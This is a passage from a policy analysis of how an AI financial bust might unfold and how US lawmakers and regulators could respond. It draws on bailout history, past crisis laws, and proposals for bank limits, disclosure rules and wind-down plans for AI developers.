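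Today's builders also have stronger finances than many telecoms companies did, although they have started to borrow much more. Demand is easier to see too. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in almost $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but some of that demand comes from customers that still depend on investors' money.

An AI bust would also leave behind different assets than the telecoms bust did. Fibre stays useful for decades, and owners can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. People who bought telecoms networks cheaply after 2002 could therefore wait years for traffic to grow. AI chips lose value much faster, although experts disagree about how fast.

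Advisor Perspectives (2025) puts the life of AI chips at perhaps five years. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive says its chips and servers last five or six years, while the investment firm Research Affiliates thinks AI hardware may be obsolete in as little as three. Amazon has some interest in a longer estimate, because it spreads the cost over more years and raises the company's reported profit. Experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expect chips to be useful for training large models for only 18 months to three years, and then for lighter work for several more.

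WorldCom spent 21 months in bankruptcy. The table shows how much of its value a new asset would keep over that time if it lost value at a steady rate. The 25-year life for fibre is an assumption.

| Asset | Useful life | Value left after 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | 25 years | 93% |
| Chips, Amazon's longer estimate | 6 years | 71% |
| Chips, Advisor Perspectives' estimate | 5 years | 65% |
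| Chips, Research Affiliates' estimate | 3 years | 42% |
| Chips used only for training, shortest estimate | 18 months | 0% |

The steady rate probably overstates the value of chips, whose price can drop suddenly when a better one comes out. One expert also told CNN that about 9% of AI chips fail in a year, so roughly a quarter would fail within three years. Old chips could have other uses, such as in networks that link unused processors in homes, offices and universities (Fortune, 2025), but the research firm that proposed this could not say how many chips anyone was using that way. Buildings and power connections, which make up the rest of a data centre, should hold their value better.

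Lenders with a claim on chips would therefore want a quick sale, even at a poor price, and would oppose a long reorganisation like WorldCom's. Officials would have less time to arrange a merger or decide whether to help. A government that bought idle chips to support their price, hoping to resell them when demand recovered, would probably lose most of its money.

Surplus fibre kept competing with new cable for years, which held prices down for every network owner. Companies that survived an AI bust could start building again sooner, because surplus chips would be obsolete within a few years.

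### How the choice of cases misleads

People remember Chrysler because Congress argued about it for months, but they seldom hear about companies that went bankrupt without asking for help, or that asked privately and didn't get it. Suppose 200 large companies fail over several decades and the government rescues six of them, or 3%. If histories of bailouts cover all six rescues but only four of the other 194 failures, six of the ten cases a reader sees, or 60%, will be rescues.

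Most lists of precedents, including the table at the start of this section, overrepresent rescues. Seven of the table's eight cases involve public money or guarantees, and Penn Central is among those seven only because the government later paid for its trains. Pan Am, Enron and Bethlehem Steel were also famous American companies, and they went bankrupt without a bailout. GAO's study can't correct this bias, because GAO chose its four programmes from those that Congress had approved. The study is useful for learning how to design a rescue, but it offers little help in judging how likely one is.

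The rescued companies are also weak precedents for an AI developer because they were unusually large employers. Chrysler had 134,000 workers, many in one region with high unemployment, and General Motors had more. OpenAI employs far fewer. Its best claim to resemble the rescued companies is its importance to national security, but the government kept Iridium's satellites working for much the same reason without saving the company's investors.

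There is also a bias in the other direction. Robert Reich, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls cases such as Lockheed and Chrysler "only the most visible" bailouts. Tariffs, import quotas and relief from taxes or regulation also help failing companies, but historians rarely count them as rescues. New York City's case suggests another motive that a list of companies would miss, since GAO found that the federal government acted as much because of uncertainty about the effects of a bankruptcy as because of any particular harm. No frontier developer has failed yet either, and officials who could not predict the damage might choose less visible help, such as faster permits or a larger defence contract, well before anyone proposed a rescue law.

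## When financial failure led to new rules

Large failures have sometimes led Congress to write new rules for a whole industry, whether or not it rescued anyone. The table shows how many months passed between the first big bankruptcy and when the president signed the new rules into law.

| Failure | Law that followed | Months | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Insull's utility group, April 1932 | Public Utility Holding Company Act, August 1935 | 40 | Break-up of layered utility groups, and SEC control of their borrowing |
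| Enron, December 2001, then WorldCom | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 8 | Executives certify accounts, a new regulator for auditors, tests of internal controls |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 | A council of regulators, wind-down plans, derivatives rules, a consumer bureau |
| FTX, November 2022 | GENIUS Act, July 2025 | 32 | Reserves behind stablecoins, but no general rules for crypto exchanges |

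### Insull's pyramid

Samuel Insull, a Chicago businessman, controlled companies that supplied electricity and gas in about 30 states through layers of holding companies, each of which had borrowed to buy shares in the layer below.

In a simplified example, an operating company owns $100 million of power stations, paid for with $60 million of bonds and $40 million of shares. A holding company buys half the shares for $20 million, raising $12 million from bonds and $8 million from its shareholders. A second holding company buys half of the first one's shares for $4 million, of which it borrows $2.4 million and raises the other $1.6 million from shareholders. An investor who buys half of the second company's shares, for $800,000, controls all $100 million of power stations.

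If the power stations lose 10% of their value, the operating company's shares fall to $30 million. The first holding company's stake is then worth $15 million, which leaves $3 million for its shareholders after it repays its bonds. The second holding company's stake in the first is worth $1.5 million, less than its debt, so it is insolvent even though the operating company can still pay all its creditors.

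Insull had sold shares to his customers and employees, so the collapse hurt hundreds of thousands of small investors. Franklin Roosevelt attacked him by name in the 1932 presidential campaign. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had been investigating utility holding companies since 1928, so Congress had years of its evidence when it took up a bill in 1935.

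The act generally limited each group to one connected utility system, with no more than two layers of holding companies above it. It also barred holding companies from borrowing from their own operating companies. Congress did not repeal it until 2005, perhaps because the groups that had fought it hardest no longer existed in their old form.

### Enron, WorldCom and Sarbanes-Oxley

Enron, an energy trader, hid debts in special-purpose companies and went bankrupt in December 2001. Many of its employees lost their jobs and the retirement savings they held in Enron shares. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. A Senate committee approved a stricter one on 18 June, but its prospects were uncertain until WorldCom admitted a $3.8 billion accounting fraud a week later. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 35 days after that admission.

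The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, and those who knowingly certified false ones could go to prison. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required the SEC to make companies disclose important off-balance-sheet arrangements.

Investors' losses alone did not lead Congress to pass this law. US share values fell by $8.3 trillion after the dot-com bubble burst, according to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), but Congress passed no comparable reform until two frauds were exposed.

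### Dodd-Frank and FTX

After 2008, people blamed mortgage lenders, banks, rating agencies, regulators and borrowers, and Congress had no single draft bill that dealt with all of them. *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now* attributes the delay before Dodd-Frank partly to a shortage of ready-made ideas. Some of the law's ideas did exist beforehand, such as the consumer finance agency that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed in 2007.

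The Treasury secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that Dodd-Frank created. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), one of the council's purposes is to end investors' and creditors' expectations that the government will help large financial companies.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had all the features that seem to have made Congress act quickly in 2002. It owed money to more than a million customers and other creditors. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. A bill to regulate crypto trading was already before the Senate, but Bankman-Fried had lobbied for it, which became an embarrassment once FTX failed. Most of FTX's customers also lived outside the United States, and regulators disagreed about which agency should oversee such exchanges.

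Congress passed the GENIUS Act 32 months after FTX collapsed. The act covers stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, and it would not have stopped FTX from spending its customers' deposits. By the time it passed, the bankrupt company had found enough money to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth in dollars in November 2022. Part of that money came from shares in Anthropic, which FTX had bought for about $500 million and its administrators sold for about $1.3 billion.

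A quick law is therefore more likely when many ordinary people have lost money, the culprit is obvious and a bill is already written, but these conditions don't guarantee one. The bill also needs supporters whom the scandal hasn't discredited. Elections matter too. The laws of 1935 and 2010 both passed after voters had given one party the presidency and large majorities in Congress.

An AI developer's failure might anger fewer voters than Enron's did, because OpenAI's shareholders are mostly professional investors, although Anthropic's listing has brought in ordinary ones. A general slump would hurt far more people. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a bust on the scale of the dot-com crash would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. But Congress would have no fraud to respond to if managers had disclosed their commitments and merely misjudged demand.

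### Romano and Coffee on crisis laws

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks Congress makes bad laws in a crisis. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she reviewed existing research on several of the act's requirements and found that most studies gave little reason to expect the requirements to help. For example, auditors who also sold consulting services did not generally do worse audits. She argues that Congress, in its hurry, adopted ideas that reformers had been promoting for years, whether or not they would have prevented Enron's fraud.

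The cost of the act's internal control tests supports her argument. The SEC had expected them to cost an average company about $91,000 a year, but a 2005 survey of mostly large companies found an average of more than $4 million in the first year.

Romano says such mistakes can last for decades because laws are hard to repeal. She proposes that financial laws passed in a crisis should expire after a few years unless Congress reviews and renews them.

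John Coffee of Columbia Law School replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that reformers can beat the financial industry only right after a disaster, because the industry is well organised and well funded, while investors are numerous and each has little at stake. Once the public loses interest, lobbyists win exemptions, delays and smaller budgets for regulators. An expiry date on the rules would make the lobbyists' work easier, because they would only have to stop Congress from voting to renew them.

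The disagreement depends on what Congress does in quiet years. Suppose it passes only one in five contested financial bills in those years. A permanent law then has an 80% chance of surviving a repeal attempt, while a law that needs renewal has a 20% chance. If the quality of the rules doesn't affect these odds, an expiry date removes good and bad rules at the same rate, so Romano's proposal works only if the review changes how members vote.

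Recent experience mostly supports Coffee's argument. The Defense Production Act lapsed in 2025 although few politicians opposed it. Dodd-Frank has no general expiry date, but in 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face the law's stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had $211 billion, so it was under lighter rules when it failed. In August 2025 the CFA Institute Systemic Risk Council (2025) objected to a plan to reduce capital requirements at the eight largest US banking groups.

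The SEC also dropped one of the rules that would now be most useful for AI. After Sarbanes-Oxley, it made companies publish a table of their contractual obligations, sorted by when payments fell due. It ended this requirement in 2020, arguing that most of the information appeared elsewhere. Companies must still describe their important cash commitments, but investors have to do more work to compare them.

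However, some later changes were sensible corrections. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted small listed companies from having auditors check their internal controls, a requirement that had been expensive for companies of their size.

An expiry date would suit technical AI rules, such as a threshold based on how much computing a model used, because they may be out of date within two years. A duty to disclose debts and purchase commitments will stay useful much longer, so Congress has less reason to make it temporary.

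Ramzanali tries to avoid hurried lawmaking by asking Congress to debate reforms before a crash. New Consensus has likewise proposed a framework for future crises, the Won't Get Fooled Again Act. But Romano would recognise some of Ramzanali's proposals, such as a ban on advertising based on personal data and limits on workplace surveillance, as unrelated to a financial crisis. Those may be good policies, but neither would stop a developer from signing computing contracts it can't afford. *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026) presents Ramzanali's view of a crash as an opportunity to reform the technology sector, and treating a crash that way is how unrelated measures get into crisis laws.

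### What has prompted US action on AI so far

The table sorts the main federal actions towards frontier developers in 2025 and 2026 by their apparent cause.

| Date | Action | Main cause | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | FTC report on cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic | Competition between companies | No new duties |
| January 2025 | President Trump replaces President Biden's AI order | Rivalry with China and dislike of regulation | Fewer duties |
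| June 2025 | Commerce Department turns its AI Safety Institute towards standards and security risks | Security | Voluntary testing |
| September 2025 | FTC orders chatbot makers to answer questions about harm to children | Safety | They had to answer |
| Early 2026 | Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Dispute over military use | Threat to its defence business |
| June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Safety and security | Temporary limits on sales |
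| June 2026 | Senators introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act | Finances | None, because it is only a bill |
| November 2026 | Federal Reserve report covers data-centre borrowing | Finances | None |

All the actions that restricted developers or forced them to act came from worries about safety or security. Financial worries have so far produced letters, warnings and a bill. Anthropic is an especially clear example because it was growing fast when the government acted against it. Its annualised revenue was nearing $20 billion during its dispute with the Pentagon, according to a news report that Ramzanali cites.

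Politicians began asking about AI's finances soon after OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal backstop. Rep. Foster's office (2025) published a letter of 20 November 2025 asking the Financial Stability Oversight Council to review the risks of AI financing. In a letter of 22 January 2026, senators raised AI companies' debt with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They wanted a formal inquiry that would compel financial companies to hand over data, but the Treasury never confirmed it would open one, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026).

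The Treasury had, however, drafted its own report on the damage that a repeat of the dot-com bust could do, according to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Disruption*. No frontier developer has failed, so it is not yet known how officials would respond to a failure. Financial regulators also did little about Enron until it collapsed in 2001.

### Whether financial rules would make models safer

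A law that Congress wrote after a developer's bankruptcy would probably deal with debts, accounts and lenders. The AI Bubble Transparency Act, for example, would make the Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, collect data on what banks, insurers and private credit funds have invested in AI. The Financial Stability Oversight Council would then publish a report and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the Act would not require anyone to test a model.

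Some people preparing for a crash also doubt that advanced AI is as powerful as its makers say. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, puts the financial danger first. Lawmakers who shared his view would have little reason to add rules about dangerous capabilities.

Financial rules could still help indirectly. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic engineer who reported that the company had misled investors about its safety tests would probably be protected. An engineer who reported only that a model was dangerous might instead have to rely on a law written for such reports, like the one California passed in 2025.

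A large crisis law can also include measures that have little to do with the immediate cause, as Dodd-Frank did with its consumer bureau. Ramzanali's proposals include a new agency for AI and digital markets, and Congress could give that agency power over model safety. Someone would have to draft the safety provisions in advance and persuade Congress that they belonged in a financial law.

### Whether money trouble weakens safety work

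No frontier developer has come close enough to bankruptcy to provide direct evidence of how financial trouble affects safety. Studies of other industries suggest that it can make companies less safe. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly among smaller carriers. In 2016 Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that workers at American companies suffered more injuries when their employers were short of money. AI developers also have to protect people outside the company, who may never learn which tests it skipped.

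A developer would save little by dismissing its safety staff. Three hundred employees at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's cash outflow. Delaying a release costs more. If a new model would raise quarterly revenue of $10 billion by 10%, a month of extra testing would cost about $330 million in lost sales. A developer that has to impress investors before its next funding round would therefore be most tempted to shorten its tests.

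Competition can weaken safety commitments even at a company with plenty of money. OpenAI had no trouble raising money in 2024, but in May of that year it disbanded its team for controlling very advanced AI, less than a year after promising the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and complained that products had taken priority over safety.

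Anthropic's early safety policy committed it to pausing in some circumstances. In February 2026 the company replaced such commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026). Investors valued the company at about $380 billion at the time. In Senate testimony on 11 June, West (2026) blamed market incentives in general for a "race to the bottom".

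A severe cash shortage could reduce some risks, because a developer that can't pay for training can't build a more powerful model. But it would still have to pay people to protect its existing models from theft and misuse.

### Limits on bank lending

Vamvakidis and Wu recommend two kinds of limit on banks, one of which would make them hold more capital against loans to AI and related sectors. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion to data-centre companies and must fund 10% of it, or $1 billion, with shareholders' money. If supervisors raised the requirement by half, the bank would need another $500 million from shareholders. If shareholders expect a 12% return and lenders accept 4%, using shareholders' money in place of borrowed money would cost the bank $40 million a year. To cover that, it would have to charge about 0.4 percentage points more interest on the loans. The increase is unlikely to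 stop a building boom, but the bank would have $500 million more to absorb losses.

The other limit, on how much a bank lends to the sector, could do more. Large US banks generally may not lend a single borrower more than 25% of their core capital. But a bank with $100 billion of capital could still lend $4 billion each to 12 data-centre companies that all rent to OpenAI, or $48 billion in total. US rules make banks add together loans to borrowers that depend on one another, but only if one of those borrowers accounts for more than 5% of capital, and each of these accounts for only 4%. If OpenAI failed and the bank lost 40% of the $48 billion, it would lose about $19 billion. A $25 billion limit on all loans that depend on the same tenant would cut the loss to $10 billion.

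Both kinds of limit could push lending towards private credit funds. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has complained that bank regulation has already done this, according to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI*, and it supports simplifying the rules. Supervisors would therefore have to count a bank's loans to funds that lend to data centres, using the kind of data that the AI Bubble Transparency Act would collect.

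### Disclosure, separation and a ban on fire sales

*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 paper from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, recommends that large private companies follow the same disclosure rules as listed ones. This is probably its strongest proposal, because it would have prevented much of October's confusion over OpenAI's revenue. The AI Now Institute would go further and ban listed companies from using special-purpose companies to keep data-centre investments off their balance sheets.

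The Open Markets Institute wants the government to let developers fail and to spend public money on workers, pensioners and utility customers. It points out that several airlines went bankrupt even after getting government help following the September 2001 attacks. But it also wants to stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or smaller cloud companies cheaply after a crash. That would preserve competition if another buyer could run the models. If none could, the ban might force the developer to close, and its creditors would lose more.

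The group's case against a rescue has another weakness. *No Bailouts* argues that AI companies pose no real risk of contagion, but in October the same organisation warned that a crash could spread well beyond technology (reported in Wilkins, 2026, *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow*). The two positions are consistent if the losses spread through lenders and pension funds, which the government could help directly. A worried official could still use the October warning to argue for rescuing the developer.

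Ramzanali proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI", which would separate the companies that make AI models from those that own data centres. The original Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash* says the Act's repeal in the late 1990s set the stage for the 2008 crisis. That link is weak, because Bear Stearns and Lehman were investment banks without a large ordinary bank, so the Act would have allowed most of what they did.

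Separation would end many circular deals, because a cloud company could no longer own part of the developer that rents its servers. It would also remove some of the investors most able to cover a developer's shortfall. Google DeepMind would lose the parent company that funds it and might have to seek outside funding, as OpenAI does.

### Supervising the most important developers

Lenny Mendonca and Martin Baily, writing on Interest.co.nz, want regulators to identify the AI providers, cloud companies and chipmakers that the financial system can't easily do without, and to require them to disclose more. Mehta proposes a similar category, the "Systemically Important AI Institution", for developers whose failure or compromise would affect the rest of the AI industry.

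Mehta adapts bank capital rules to the risks of models that developers use internally. To estimate how much harm a misbehaving model could do, he multiplies the computing used to train it by its autonomy and its reach, both scored from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of computing, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2 scores 10. If the developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.8, the score rises to 40. Developers would need stronger safeguards, such as isolated networks and independent audits, for models with higher scores.

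Mehta also counts hours of testing, but gives less weight to hours from testers who have limited access or depend on the developer. Hours from a fully independent expert who can only type questions into the model get a weight of 0.2, so 1,000 hours count as 200. He describes these weights as placeholders.

A developer could meet all of these requirements and still run out of cash, because none of them measures whether it can pay its bills. Supervisors would need a separate financial test. Mehta also acknowledges that AI changes within weeks or months, which leaves little time for judgement, and that official scores could give false assurance.

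The record of supervising large financial companies outside banking is discouraging. The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four of them for Federal Reserve supervision in 2013 and 2014. The insurer MetLife won a court case against its designation in 2016, and the council had released the other three by October 2018. The policy had some effect, since GE Capital sold most of its business partly to escape supervision. Mehta notes that the council made designation easier in 2023 and in 2026 proposed reversing part of that change.

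Official designation might also make lenders expect a rescue, which would let the developer borrow more cheaply than its rivals.

### Wind-down plans

Dodd-Frank requires the largest banks to write plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could go through bankruptcy without a rescue. In 2016 US regulators jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks and required those banks to revise them. Writing the plans can reveal problems early, such as a service that the whole bank depends on but that belongs to one subsidiary.

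Governments may still ignore the plans in an emergency. When the Swiss bank Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the authorities had a plan to wind it down, but they instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS and supported the deal with public guarantees.

Mehta suggests similar plans for retiring a dangerous model or shutting it down in an emergency. A plan for a developer that runs out of money would have to answer other questions:

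- Which computing contracts does the developer need to serve customers, and can it keep them without also keeping those for training?
- Who guards the model weights until a sale closes, and who pays them?
- Which hospitals, banks or government agencies would need time to move to another model?
- Which possible buyers could run the models safely and obtain official approval?

The developer would also need to set aside cash for this, such as the $600 million in the earlier bankruptcy example. OpenAI uses up that much in about five days. The developer could put the money in a trust that its other creditors can't claim, and reserve part of it for security and safety staff.

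No US law requires such a plan. Federal agencies could start by asking a developer for one before signing a large contract, which would not require a new regulator. They would have to check the plan regularly, because one based on last year's suppliers and models could be useless by the time the developer needed it.
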